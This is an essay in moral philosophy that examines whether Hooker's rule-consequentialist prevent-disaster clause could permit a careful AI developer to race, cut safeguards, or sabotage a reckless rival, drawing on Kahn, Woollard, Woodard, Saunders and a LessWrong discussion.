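# Whether a rival's recklessness triggers rule consequentialism's prevent-disaster clause for AI developers

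## Rule consequentialism and the case of a reckless rival

Rule consequentialism is the moral theory that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. The idea dates back at least to 1712, when George Berkeley wrote that the public good should guide us when we frame moral laws, and that in ordinary life we should simply follow those laws. The version discussed here comes from Brad Hooker, a philosopher at the University of Reading. His code includes a prevent-disaster clause, which requires people to break other rules when that is necessary to prevent a disaster.

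Advanced AI is a hard case for the prevent-disaster clause. Suppose one company develops the technology carefully and believes that a competitor is developing it recklessly enough to risk disaster. Does the clause then allow the careful company to race, drop some of its own safeguards, or sabotage the competitor? If so, it is unclear how much still separates rule consequentialism from act consequentialism, the simpler theory that judges each act directly by its results.

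### Two criteria of wrongness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) defines act consequentialism as the view that an act is wrong if and only if some available alternative would have resulted in more good. Almost nobody recommends using this criterion of wrongness to make decisions, and Hooker's *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (2020) explains why. People often lack the information they would need, and getting it can take more time and effort than the choice is worth. They miscalculate, especially when they are in a hurry or biased in their own favour. And nobody could trust neighbours who would steal or lie whenever they calculated that it would do more good. So act consequentialists also tell people to live mostly by familiar rules.

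Act and rule consequentialism disagree when following a good rule does less good than breaking it. Hooker imagines an employee who left work early yesterday and whose boss asks about it. A lie would go undetected, and the truth would only cause friction. Telling the truth is wrong by the act-consequentialist criterion, even though act consequentialists advise a general habit of honesty. Rule consequentialists consider it right because the best code forbids lying and this lie isn't needed to prevent a disaster.

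*Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* gives Hooker's more detailed criterion, on which an act is wrong if it breaks the ideal code. The ideal code is the set of rules with the greatest expected value when the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalise it. Value means well-being, with some priority for the worst off.

To internalise a rule, a person must have motives and dispositions shaped by it, not just be able to recite it. Hooker refers to new generations so that existing prejudices don't affect how rules are evaluated. Teaching tolerance to adults who were raised to discriminate by religion is hard, and he does not want that difficulty to count against tolerance. By the same reasoning, an AI industry already used to racing could not object to a rule against it on the grounds that the habit is hard to unlearn.

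Giving priority to the worst off can change which code is best. Hooker compares two codes for a society with one group of 10,000 people and another of 100,000. Under the first code, each member of the small group has 1 unit of well-being and everyone else has 10, for a total of 1,010,000. Under the second, they have 8 and 9, for a total of 980,000. The first code has the higher total, but if the well-being of the worse-off group counts double, the second is ahead by 1,060,000 to 1,020,000. Hooker regards the choice between these two ways of counting as unsettled.

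Hooker's full statement of rule consequentialism in *Ideal Code, Real World*, quoted in Driver's (2002) review of the book, also includes a tie-breaker. When several codes are equally good, the one closest to conventional morality prevails. A new exception for AI companies would therefore lose to the familiar rules if it were expected to do no more good than they would.

### Whose probabilities count

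Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Hooker's illustration, an act has a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of one worth −3. Its expected value is 2 − 1.8, or 0.2. The same arithmetic applies to a code, though in practice with much rougher numbers.

Hooker's *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* uses an example to argue against judging a code by its actual results. A society relaxes its sexual prohibitions to allow more pleasure between consenting adults, and then a disease that nobody foresaw spreads through the population. It would be ridiculous to blame people for having followed the rules that looked best on the evidence, and Hooker ties wrongness closely to blame.

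The probabilities used to judge a code must be justified, since a code does not become ideal just because somebody holds wild views about its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests basing the estimates on the evidence available at the time, even if some people have not absorbed it. Hooker leaves open exactly which standpoint the estimates should be made from.

These probabilities concern codes, which is easy to overlook when the subject is AI. A rule consequentialist needs to estimate what would happen if people generally accepted a rule about reckless rivals, including what would happen when labs misjudged their rivals. One lab's confidence about one competitor is at most a small part of the evidence. Hooker points out that bias towards ourselves can make us underestimate the size and likelihood of the harm our choices do to others when those choices benefit us. This gives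 us reason to expect misjudgement from a company that stands to gain from finishing first.

### People who do not accept the code

If everyone accepted and followed the moral code, rules about punishment would have no use, and since every rule takes effort to teach, the ideal code would leave them out. That code would be useless for dealing with wrongdoers. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable Versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, therefore evaluate codes on the assumption that about 90% of people internalise them. They present the figure as a compromise that is high enough to keep the idea that moral rules are for the whole of society, but low enough to make the problem of non-compliance visible. Michael Ridge objects that any single figure is arbitrary and would instead average a code's results over all levels of acceptance. Others would ask which code is best to teach to everyone,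 whatever the resulting level of acceptance, though *Acceptance based or teaching based rule consequentialism* (2025) concludes that this formulation is no better.

The 90% is a share of humanity, so we can't infer from it how many AI companies accept the code. But because the theory assumes that some people won't accept the code, it allows for a reckless rival from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Holly Smith's point that the value of a code depends on what the other 10% believe and are disposed to do, and how much the rival matters depends on this too. Conflict is rare if the 10% live by something close to the majority's code, but enforcement matters far more if their rules clash with it often and violently. A dissenting minority that included the heads of a few well-funded AI labs would be of the second kind, however small it was.

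To discourage free riding, the rules Hooker and Fletcher list do not require "kindness or self-denying restraint" towards people who refuse to show the same in return. This exception does not settle the matter in favour of a careful lab whose competitor won't hold back, because most of the people an AI accident would hurt are bystanders who have not refused to show anyone restraint. Hooker and Fletcher also hold that some rules, such as the one against killing innocent people, bind whether or not others accept them.

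### What it costs to teach a rule

Getting people to internalise a code's rules takes time, attention and effort from teachers and learners in every generation. It takes more when the rules are more numerous, more complex, or go more strongly against natural inclination. This burden is the code's internalisation cost, which is distinct from the burden of following the code.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two codes. Code A is fairly simple and undemanding, and its expected value once people have accepted it is *n*. Code B is more complicated and more demanding, and its expected value after acceptance is *n* + 5. Getting people to internalise the code subtracts 1 from A's value and 7 from B's, which leaves *n* − 1 for A and *n* − 2 for B. Code A is better by 1 because B's refinements add 5 to the value after acceptance but subtract 6 more during internalisation.

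A code with more exceptions can still beat a simpler one. If B's internalisation cost had been 5, B would have come out ahead by 1. But an exception's benefits must exceed the internalisation cost it adds, so pointing to cases where it would help is not enough to justify it. Exceptions can also reduce trust, which the arithmetic leaves out. People who know that others accept a heavily qualified rule against stealing will trust them less, and each qualification gives a would-be thief a possible excuse. This is the start of Hooker's answer to the collapse objection, the charge that rule consequentialism ends up demanding the same acts as act consequentialism.

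### The careful lab and the reckless rival

In the reference case, a careful lab competes with a reckless rival. The careful lab tests its systems before release and keeps safeguards in place, and it has publicly promised to take some of these steps. The rival skips them. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what a human can) is faster and easier without regard for safety. So the rival has an advantage if neither lab changes its approach, and the careful lab believes that a win for the rival would be much more dangerous than its own.

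*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the same state of mind "benevolent preemption", in which an actor believes that its rivals' safety protocols are strictly worse than its own and concludes that the danger is greater unless it moves first. The definition does not require the belief to be true, and two labs can hold it about each other. If a lab invokes the prevent-disaster clause because of such a belief and the facts do not warrant it, the case is a false alarm.

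William Saunders worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, which prepared for the problem of controlling AI systems smarter than their supervisors. Saunders's *Principles for the AGI Race* explicitly applies rule consequentialism to this situation. Saunders argues that picking whichever action seems best for the world ignores the ways one's picture of the world may be wrong or one's thinking corrupt. Saunders proposes asking instead which rules would be good for people in a similar situation to adopt, including people who are mistaken. This test is narrower than Hooker's, which asks about a code for everyone, but both move from one's own case to a rule for many.

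The careful lab has three possible responses besides carrying on as before. They break different rules, so an argument that excuses one may not excuse the others.

A developer facing a reckless rival can race to finish first while keeping its own safety steps. Doing so would risk breaking the rule against imposing grave risk on others. Hooker's lists contain no separate rule about risk, but one follows from the rule against injuring people, since a code that forbade harm but allowed any gamble with other people's lives would protect nobody. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the ordinary rule with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two of the passenger's family members. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström argues that AI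 developers have a stronger obligation to hold back than the driver does, because far more lives are at stake, no reliable estimate of the probability exists, and the driver, unlike the developers, asked first. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though Häggström hesitates to base a prohibition on that calculation alone.

It is open to dispute whether racing with every safety step in place breaks this rule. It might, because the steps may not be good enough and speed leaves everyone less time to find out. Saunders would not forbid all such risks, but would allow people to impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit, perhaps benefits ten times the harms, and a review by independent parties.

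The lab can also drop tests or safeguards to gain speed. This breaks the rule against grave risk more plainly, and if the lab had promised those steps, it also breaks the rule about keeping promises. Writers on the subject often treat cutting safety steps as part of racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for instance, describes racing as involving a willingness to sacrifice some safety for competitive advantage. The two need to be kept separate, because a lab can race without cutting safety steps, and the rule about promises is relevant only when it cuts them.

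Pre-emption means stopping the rival by means that would normally be wrong: sabotaging its computers, stealing its research, or deceiving it or its backers. (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses "preemption" to mean getting there first, which is racing.) The rules at stake, against harm, theft and deceit, are central to any code Hooker would recognise. Saunders mentions the wartime sabotage of heavy-water production in Norway and the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, and allows that something similar might be better than a dangerous race if some party were behaving recklessly. But Saunders would not condone it today, or by any actor other than a government.

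An act consequentialist would ask whether each of these responses does more good than the alternatives on this occasion. On Hooker's theory, the ideal code has to serve doctors, drivers and everyone else, so it will contain a general clause about disasters rather than a special rule for AI labs. The question is then whether people do better with a reading of that clause on which a rival's recklessness can trigger it, or with a stricter one.

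Suppose labs that have learned the permissive reading sometimes invoke it. On a share *p* of those occasions, the rival really is reckless and the response helps, with an average gain *G*. The rest are false alarms or responses that backfire, with an average loss *L*. Let *c* be the extra harm per occasion from teaching the permissive reading, including the trust it destroys. Roughly, the permissive reading is better only if *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*. With invented values of 100 for *G* and *L* and 10 for *c*, the labs have to be right more than 55% of the time. If *L* is 300 instead, they have to be right more than 77.5% of the time.

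Philosophy can help us decide what counts as a gain or a loss and how much priority the worst off should have, but we need evidence to estimate *p* and to predict how a rival reacts when the careful lab speeds up. Some critics object to rule consequentialism because it makes moral rules depend on such facts. In their view, familiar moral rules are necessarily justified, whatever human nature is like. A rule consequentialist has to accept this dependence. Two people who agree on every point of Hooker's theory can still disagree about whether the careful lab may race, because one expects the rival to slow down if the lab holds back and the other does not.

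## What the prevent-disaster clause says

Hooker's prevent-disaster clause is part of the ideal code. People would learn it along with the rules against assault, theft, promise-breaking and lying, which it can override. Hooker introduces it for cases in which disaster threatens unless somebody breaks one of these rules or acts against the interests of their own children or friends. The clause outweighs the rule against lying, for instance, only when a lie is the only way to prevent the disaster.

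The idea is older than Hooker's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it to Richard Brandt, one of the main developers of modern rule consequentialism, and cites his essays from 1988 and 1989. Hooker took up a similar principle in 1990 and developed it in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). The examples in this literature are mostly promises, lies and rescues, and readers have to infer the clause's limits from those.

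### The problems it was meant to solve

Critics have long accused rule consequentialists of rule worship, which means keeping to a rule even when doing so will obviously be disastrous. In the stock example, a murderer asks where the intended victim is. A rule against lying with no exceptions seems to oblige you to give the victim away, and Driver notes that the clause removes that obligation. In Hooker's own example, keeping a fairly minor promise would stop you from preventing a death or long-lasting misery. A theory that required you to keep the promise would look wrong to act consequentialists and to anyone else who thinks breaking a promise is sometimes justified.

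Woodard (2022), in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, argues that the clause is more than an ad hoc answer to the objection, because a code that contains it does better by Hooker's own test than a code that lacks it. A comparison that Hooker makes for another purpose helps to show why. Suppose one way of making decisions leads to 990 acts with the best possible results and 10 disasters, while another leads to 1,000 acts that all fall slightly short of the best. The second may well do more good in total, since a few disasters can outweigh hundreds of small gains.

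That reasoning also counts against a loosely worded clause. If people occasionally cause a disaster by invoking it, those disasters could outweigh the many times it helps.

The clause also deals with the bad results of keeping rules that other people break. In *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, Podgorski describes the "ideal world objection" to simple forms of rule consequentialism, which is that some rules would be excellent if everyone followed them but are extremely poor guides when some people don't. Derek Parfit's example is pacifism, which has good results among pacifists but bad ones among aggressors. In Hooker's example, ten people have fallen off a ship and ten others are on deck, each able to throw a lifejacket. "Throw one lifejacket" would be a good rule if all ten people on deck followed it. But if you throw yours and the other nine do nothing, stopping at one would leave nine people to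 drown.

Part of the answer to the problem of partial compliance is to choose rules for a world where not everyone accepts them. Podgorski counts Brandt and Hooker among the philosophers who made the theory less idealistic in this way. The other part is a duty strong enough to take precedence when ordinary rules fail. In his 1990 article *Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker replies to the problem with a strong principle against allowing serious harm. He also raises the difficulty that such a principle may demand far too much of the people who obey it.

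A weaker exception for non-compliance is easy to confuse with the prevent-disaster clause. Suppose a good rule requires everyone to accept some burden for the sake of the environment, and nobody else is accepting it. David Lyons objected that it would be unfair to require you to carry on alone, and Douglas Portmore has added that you would have no sufficient reason to do so if it achieved nothing. Hooker reports Parfit's reply that the best code would include a rule against making sacrifices that do no good. That rule excuses people from pointless burdens, but it doesn't permit them to injure, rob or deceive anybody. Permission to do those things would have to come from the prevent-disaster clause, which has stricter conditions.

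### How large a disaster each rule needs

What counts as a disaster depends on which rule you would have to break. In a passage from *Ideal Code, Real World* that Woodard quotes, Hooker says the threat of a small disaster is enough to justify breaking a small promise. He requires a larger disaster to justify stealing, and a much larger one to justify inflicting serious physical harm on innocent people.

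Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, gives a good argument that the theory needs such a scale. If the same standard applied to every rule, one death would either always count as a disaster or never count as one. If it never counted, you may not break a promise to save a life, and if it always counted, you may cut off one person's legs to save another. Both verdicts are absurd, and a code that taught either would be unlikely to have the best results. Hooker thinks a single death can be disaster enough for some prohibitions, and Woollard cites the example of the rule against a soldier deserting a post.

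The scale also varies within a single rule. Hooker writes that people who had internalised the ideal code would break a small promise to spare someone a huge loss, but would keep a solemn promise about an important matter if breaking it would prevent only a small loss. So we need to know what a promise was about and how seriously the person made it. A company's public undertaking on safety, made so that others would rely on it, presumably belongs near the solemn end.

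The sliding scale contains no absolute prohibition, so anyone who accepts it accepts that some finite disaster would be large enough to justify seriously harming the innocent. Lawlor (2004), in *Hooker's ideal code and the sacrifice problem*, discusses the old objection that consequentialists must tell a sheriff to sacrifice an innocent person when that would produce the best outcome. Most consequentialists have wanted to avoid this conclusion, though J. J. C. Smart was willing to accept it. Hooker's code avoids it in ordinary cases, because it permits the sacrifice only when the harm prevented is very much greater than the harm done.

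Whether the clause applies can also depend on whether we measure the disaster itself or the difference that breaking the rule would make. The two can differ greatly when breaking the rule does a lot of damage of its own. Suppose a theft would prevent a death but ruin so many livelihoods that the two outcomes are almost equally bad. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker seems to allow that the clause would apply in such a case, though he calls such cases extremely exceptional. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which Hooker also wrote, sets a stricter condition, that the clause applies only when a very much larger difference in expected value is at stake.

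The stricter wording is better when the remedy is itself dangerous. Under the looser wording, a person could invoke the clause even while running a risk of disaster almost as large as the one they prevented. Teaching people to do this seems unlikely to have the best results.

### Kahn and the eight million Londoners

Kahn (2013), in *Rule consequentialism and disasters*, uses a thought experiment, which Woollard recounts, to ask where the line falls if a disaster has to reach a certain size. John must tell Harriet a lie, or a demon will spend a year torturing eight million Londoners. Clearly John should lie. He should still lie if the demon threatens only 7,999,999. Kahn supposes that if we keep removing one Londoner at a time, the number will eventually be too low to qualify as a disaster, although no single step seems to make any moral difference.

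Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the puzzle about how many grains make a heap. It is awkward for Hooker because the verdict on John's lie is supposed to depend on which side of the line the case falls on. Richard Arneson had already asked why near disasters should be treated so differently from disasters.

Kahn answers that the relevant sense of "disaster" is not vague. A situation is a disaster if and only if allowing everyone to break one or more rules of the code, when there is no other way to prevent it, has greater net value than not allowing everyone to do so. Net value is good effects minus bad effects. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the only way to stop the torture is to cut off Harriet's finger. Suppose also that a general permission for such acts does 500 units of harm through injuries and fear, and that sparing each person from torture is worth 100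 units. If *n* people are threatened, the benefit exceeds the harm when 100*n* is greater than 500, so a threat to six Londoners is a disaster and a threat to five is not.

Kahn also denies that a line drawn like this is arbitrary. He holds that a distinction is morally arbitrary only if there is insufficient moral reason to make it, and that rule consequentialists have such a reason because the best code makes the distinction. He also argues that every plausible ethical theory needs something like a disaster clause, so even if "disaster" did turn out to be vague, rival theories would share the problem and the vagueness would be no reason to prefer them.

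The most useful word in Kahn's definition here is "everyone", because it means that a terrible threatened outcome isn't enough for the clause to apply. The test is what would happen if everyone in that kind of situation had the same permission. Both the size of the threat and the harm from the general permission affect the answer.

### Woollard's defence of a vague line

Woollard agrees with Kahn that we should understand "disaster" by asking how the best code would treat breaking the rule. But she thinks he is wrong about the sharp line, for reasons from Hooker's version of rule consequentialism.

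Woollard first objects to Kahn's example, which assumes that some number of tortured Londoners is too small to justify a lie. She replies that one Londoner facing a year of torture is enough, on both Hooker's view and the common-sense one, unless there is something special about this lie. Kahn seems to have assumed a single standard of disaster for all rules. Woollard therefore defines disaster relative to a prohibition and a context. An outcome is a disaster if the best code would permit breaking that prohibition, in that context, to avoid it. She admits that this doesn't solve the puzzle, since Kahn could replace the lie with the severed finger and start counting down again.

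Her main argument is about internalisation costs, which Kahn's version of the theory leaves out. A rule with a precise number for every combination of prohibition, sacrifice and context would be very hard to learn. It would also be hard to believe in, because people would have to see a massive moral difference between saving *n* people and saving *n* − 1, when the two cases barely differ. The larger case has one more victim, but going from *n* − 2 to *n* − 1 also adds a victim, and that is supposed to change nothing.

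Woollard draws a comparison with a code on which pain matters differently if it occurs on a Tuesday. Teachers of such a code would have to explain what is special about Tuesdays. Saying that the best code treats them differently would not satisfy anyone, because people would then ask why the best code has such an odd feature. In the finger example, the arithmetic gave a boundary of six. If the burden of teaching people to care about the gap between five and six outweighs the benefit of the precision, the best code will contain a rougher rule without that boundary.

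She acknowledges a weakness here. Rule consequentialists use internalisation costs to work out which moral judgements are correct, so they should not count a rule as costly just because people already judge it morally arbitrary. She suggests rephrasing the point in terms of coherence, so that a code which gives weight to Tuesdays without explanation is less coherent than one that does not, but she is slightly unsure whether the argument is legitimate. The simpler point, that very fine distinctions are hard to learn, does not depend on it.

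Because the line is vague, there is a range of hard cases in which breaking the rule is neither definitely permissible nor definitely forbidden. Woollard points out that Hooker's code includes dispositions to blame and to feel guilt, as well as verdicts on acts, and so avoids the conclusion that anything not definitely forbidden is permitted. In a hard case, blame may be out of place while a certain kind of regret is still required. Hooker, too, treats the imprecision as a merit, and suggests in *Ideal Code, Real World* that we would distrust a theory that stated exactly how bad things had to be before normally abhorrent acts became justified.

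Nothing in Kahn's reasoning answers this, at least for people like John, who will face a demon once in a lifetime if at all.

A sharp line is easier to justify where people regularly face the same temptation. Woollard considers the 70 mph speed limit on the M3 motorway. A definite number makes it easier for people to avoid driving dangerously and makes penalties fairer, even though nobody thinks that driving at 71 is much worse than driving at 70. Lying to save people from torture is different, she argues, because no large group of people regularly faces that choice and needs a clear rule to restrain them. She adds that rule consequentialists could adopt a precise boundary in any case where there were good reasons for one.

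Competitors in a long contest are more like the drivers than like John. They face similar choices repeatedly, they can gain by judging in their own favour, and others need to know whether they have overstepped. That is some reason to want definite limits for them, perhaps as laws or published commitments, even if the general clause that everyone learns stays vague.

Woollard also distinguishes the clause from what she calls an "escape clause", which would permit people to depart from the code itself to prevent a disaster. We might want one if people could not be brought to care about those who will live in the far future. A code protecting those future people would then be too hard to teach, and the best code might neglect them. An escape clause would need a definition of disaster that did not depend on the code. Hooker's clause is part of the code, so it cannot justify departing from it.

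### What the clause adds to the reasons people already have

Woodard approaches the clause through a series of cases. In each, you have promised a friend you would celebrate her birthday, and you can prevent some harm only by breaking the promise. The harm is tiny in the first case and grows until it is a disaster in the last. You ought to keep the promise in the first case and break it in the last, but somewhere in the middle it is unclear what you ought to do.

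Although the verdict changes across these cases, Woodard holds that you have the same two reasons in all of them, one to keep the promise and one to prevent the harm. Only their relative importance changes. Woodard finds it hard to believe that small harms give us an ordinary reason of beneficence while disasters give us a different and more powerful kind of reason. The new kind would have to replace the old one at exactly the point where breaking the promise became permissible. We would then have two changes to explain where there seems to be only one.

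He concludes that rules in the ideal code have different functions. "Keep promises" identifies a basic kind of reason. "Prevent disasters" only marks the cases in which our existing reason to prevent harm overrides opposing reasons.

So once people have weighed how bad a threatened harm is against how serious the breach would be, calling the harm a disaster adds nothing to the case for acting, because doing so only states the result of that weighing. The outweighed reason is still a reason. Woodard uses this to explain why, although both acted wrongly, our judgment of someone who let a disaster happen to keep a promise would be more complicated than our judgment of someone who let it happen for no reason.

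### Whether the clause permits or requires

Philosophers describe the clause sometimes as a permission and sometimes as a requirement. Kahn describes a clause that permits people to disregard rules when doing so is necessary to avoid disaster. Woodard describes it in one place as a rule that permits breaking other rules and in another as a rule that requires it. Hooker usually words it as a requirement. On his theory, you must break a promise if that is necessary to prevent a disaster.

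If the clause only permits people to break ordinary rules to prevent disaster, someone who doubts that the danger is real does nothing wrong by following those rules. If the clause requires them to break the rules, holding back may be blameworthy, and conscientious people would feel some pressure to act on weak evidence.

Hooker limits what the clause can require. Starvation is a disaster, and most people in rich countries could prevent some of it by giving money away. An unlimited duty to prevent disasters would require them to give until they were poor themselves, and teaching everyone to accept such a duty would take enormous effort. So Hooker requires sacrifices that are significant when added up over a whole life, and treats any further sacrifice as optional.

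Driver doubts that this limit is compatible with the clause. In her example, Molly could save hundreds of children from going blind by donating her entire fortune. On Hooker's view it appears that Molly may keep her money, though hundreds of children going blind would seem to be a disaster if anything is. Robert Noggle raises a sharper objection, which Woollard takes up. In the example, Alice has already given as much as morality can require when she comes to a pond where a small child is drowning. Rescuing the child would only dirty her clothes, yet a lifetime limit seems to let her walk on.

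Woollard's solution is to make disaster relative here as well. How much you must give up depends on the kind of sacrifice, your relationship to the victim, and how the sacrifice is connected to preventing the harm. You owe more when you are personally involved in a crisis, for example because you are nearby or only you can help. Alice must therefore save the child, but it doesn't follow that she must give to charity without limit.

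The same outcome can therefore count as a disaster for one purpose but not for another. Suppose John could save one Londoner from a year of torture only by lying to Harriet and also submitting to three months of torture himself. John may lie, but he doesn't have to go through with the plan. The Londoner's torture is bad enough to override the rule against lying, but not bad enough to oblige John to endure three months of torture.

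Hooker makes one exception to the clause's limit on self-sacrifice. As Woollard notes, *Ideal Code, Real World* supports requiring extreme self-sacrifice when nothing else would secure a good on the order of saving a significant proportion of humanity.

The exception concerns sacrifices by the person who acts. It does not lower the threshold for imposing burdens on other people, which the sliding scale still governs. If a company could avert a catastrophe of that size by giving up its profits or its lead, Hooker's exception would count in favour of requiring it to do so. Anyone claiming that the company is allowed to endanger bystanders instead would need a separate argument.

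On the most reasonable reading, the clause requires an agent to break a rule when the disaster is clear and the agent's sacrifice is moderate, but only permits it when the sacrifice exceeds Hooker's limit, unless much of humanity is threatened. In Woollard's hard cases, the clause may neither require nor permit breaking the rule.

### Four tests for invoking the clause

These texts suggest four tests that a person should pass before breaking a rule to prevent a disaster. The list is a reconstruction, and some of the tests have firmer support than others.

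1. The harm is large enough for the rule that the person would break.
2. No lesser breach would do.
3. The breach is likely to work.
4. The person's belief about all this is justified.

The sliding scale sets how much harm breaking a rule must prevent. Under the stricter wording in the Stanford Encyclopedia, we should subtract the harm the breach does from the harm it prevents before comparing the result with that threshold. An act that breaks several rules at once, such as a lie that also exposes strangers to danger, must meet the threshold for the most serious of them.

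The test of necessity also has direct support. Hooker applies the clause where breaking a rule is the only way to prevent the disaster, and Kahn's definition has the same condition. Strictly, this condition concerns only whether the disaster could be prevented without breaking any rule. But the sliding scale gives us reason to extend the test to cases where a lesser breach would be enough. If breaking a small promise would prevent the disaster, the disaster can't justify breaking someone's arm, because breaking the arm isn't necessary.

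These philosophers pay less attention to the likelihood of success. Their examples mostly stipulate that the breach will work, so the demon keeps its word and the lifejackets float. Real cases are rarely so certain, but we can assess them using expected value. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and breaking a rule would reduce its probability from 30% to 25%. The breach would reduce the expected harm by 50 units (5% of 1,000), before we subtract the harm it does. Someone who considers only the size of the disaster would overestimate the benefit of the breach by a factor of 20.

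Hooker applies expected value to codes rather than to single acts, so the argument for this test has to be indirect. If a clause let people break a rule whenever doing so had a slight chance of preventing a disaster, they would break many rules and prevent few disasters, so the best code is unlikely to contain such a clause.

A similar argument supports the test of justified belief, which relies on evidence and is the natural middle ground between requiring only sincere belief and requiring real danger. If sincere belief were enough, the clause would protect every false alarm, including those caused by the bias towards ourselves that Hooker warns about. If the danger had to be real, people often couldn't tell whether they were following the clause, and Hooker's theory would lose its close connection between wrongness and blame.

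## Whether another lab's recklessness meets the clause's conditions

The prevent-disaster clause does not depend on who or what causes the disaster. One of its stock examples, the murderer looking for a victim, involves a wrongdoer. Similarly, if a dam is about to burst above a town and someone can open the spillway only by breaking into a locked control room, breaking in is permissible whether the dam is failing because of a storm or because its owner ignored the engineers.

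The theory also assumes that some people will reject the code, so the code has to include rules for dealing with them. A code that left everyone helpless against a reckless AI developer would not serve one of its main purposes.

A catastrophe from AI could be large enough to count as a disaster for any rule on Hooker's scale. Hooker's limit on how much the clause can demand may also not apply to it. *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) argues that this limit does not hold for reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival).

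Some people in the industry may already reason this way. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Samin told employees of the AI company Anthropic that helping it stay at the frontier does more harm than good. A commenter replied by imagining someone at Anthropic who puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and at 30% if another company does. In a world of eight billion people, that difference amounts to 1.2 billion expected deaths. A lab that accepted those deaths to keep a promise about testing would look like a clear case of rule worship.

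### A rival's wrong and a preventable disaster

This argument conflates three claims: that the rival breaks a rule, that its conduct creates a risk, and that the careful lab would reduce the risk by breaking a rule itself. Only the third is relevant to the clause.

Suppose two chemical plants stand on a river that supplies a town, and the upstream plant illegally dumps enough waste to poison people. The manager of the other plant may well be justified in breaking in to close the outflow valve. But if the manager starts dumping too, on the grounds that the upstream plant does it, nobody is any safer, even though the upstream plant's wrongdoing is the same in both cases.

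Racing resembles a more ambitious plan, in which the second plant dumps 50 tonnes a year so it can undercut the first and put it out of business. The town gets 50 tonnes of poison a year instead of 100 if the plan works, but 150 if the first plant stays open.

A rival can break a rule without creating any danger, for example by going back on a promise to let outsiders test a model that could not seriously hurt anyone. It can also create danger while following every rule and taking every reasonable precaution, if it is about to release a system with a flaw that only the careful lab has found. The clause then applies just as it would to a reckless rival, because there is a disaster to prevent even though nobody is to blame.

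The rival's broken promises about testing are still evidence that its systems are risky, and they may justify punishing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts deterrence and getting dangerous people off the streets among the purposes of punishment. But just as a rule about punishing drunk drivers doesn't permit anyone else to drive drunk, a rule about punishing reckless labs doesn't permit other labs to be reckless.

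### Whether other people's lies would excuse yours

Two commenters in Samin's thread, Ben and Neel, argued about whether other companies' racing can excuse one's own. Ben described an assassin who is going to kill two people but offers to spare one if you kill the other. Ben thinks you should still be prosecuted for murder if you accept, and that firm lines like this one lead to better results, partly because people can't work out all the consequences of their actions. Ben then asked why racing towards a possible extinction should be an exception when other companies are racing, since you wouldn't start lying because the people around you lied.

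Neel answered that the cases differ because a person you don't murder stays alive, whereas if you don't race, another company may build AGI and everyone may die anyway. Neel proposed an exception for cases where a terrible outcome may well happen regardless. If you believe you can make that outcome less likely, even after allowing for your own biases and overconfidence, it is sometimes acceptable to do things that add to the danger in another way. This exception is close to a prevent-disaster clause, although Neel sets no minimum for how much the danger must fall.

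On this view, other people's lies don't excuse yours because lying back prevents nothing, whereas racing may keep a more dangerous company from winning. The exception does depend on what breaking the rule would prevent. A lie to the murderer is permissible because it saves the victim, and it would be permissible even if nobody else had ever lied.

But when people are competing, lying in return often does avert some harm. Suppose an honest candidate is losing an election to a liar and could win by lying too. She believes, perhaps correctly, that her opponent would govern much worse. Her reasoning is the same as the careful lab's. A code that let candidates lie whenever they believed this would let nearly all of them lie, because nearly all of them believe it. The code might make an exception if her opponent were planning a massacre. Even then, she would need good evidence of the plan, and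 his lies on other subjects would not be enough.

Neel's reply therefore shows what a lab would have to establish, but leaves open whether any lab has done so. Ben also argued that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not try to murder him yourself by a method that is slightly less likely to succeed. Neel instead compared racing to a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die, and Ben objected that surgeons need consent. The cases do differ in this way, because the patient can refuse the operation and ask another doctor whether it is necessary, while the people an AI race endangers can do neither.

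Neel also objected that talking about rules only shifts the disagreement to which rules have the best consequences. People will disagree about that, but evidence such as the record of how often competitors misjudge each other can settle some of it.

### Whether racing breaks a rule

The careful lab needs the clause only if it would otherwise break a rule. A company that hires more engineers to finish a better translation tool by spring is only competing, and no plausible code forbids that.

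Saunders's definition of racing excludes such cases. Alice is racing Bob if she does something that would be bad, considering its effects on other people, and justifies it by saying that it improves her chance of winning and that the world is better off if she wins. Racing in this sense always needs an excuse, even if Alice's speed has no effect on Bob's. The broader definition used here covers any speeding up that keeps safety steps in place. Under it, whether racing needs an excuse depends on how dangerous the lab's system still is after all its precautions.

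Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations showed beyond reasonable doubt that it would not. Saunders could accept the test on that evidence, but thinks even a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high. AI developers have no comparable theory for such calculations. Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence they might have, from mathematical proof down to a general feeling that the system is probably fine. Patching only the dangerous behaviour that has been found ranks near the bottom, and Saunders considers it unacceptable where the risk is catastrophic.

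One participant in Samin's thread thought a lab could race without doing wrong if it never advanced the frontier. Such a lab would match its top competitor's latest model just after release, charge a bit less, lobby for regulation and have a governance structure that really constrained it. The participant didn't think any existing lab fit this description.

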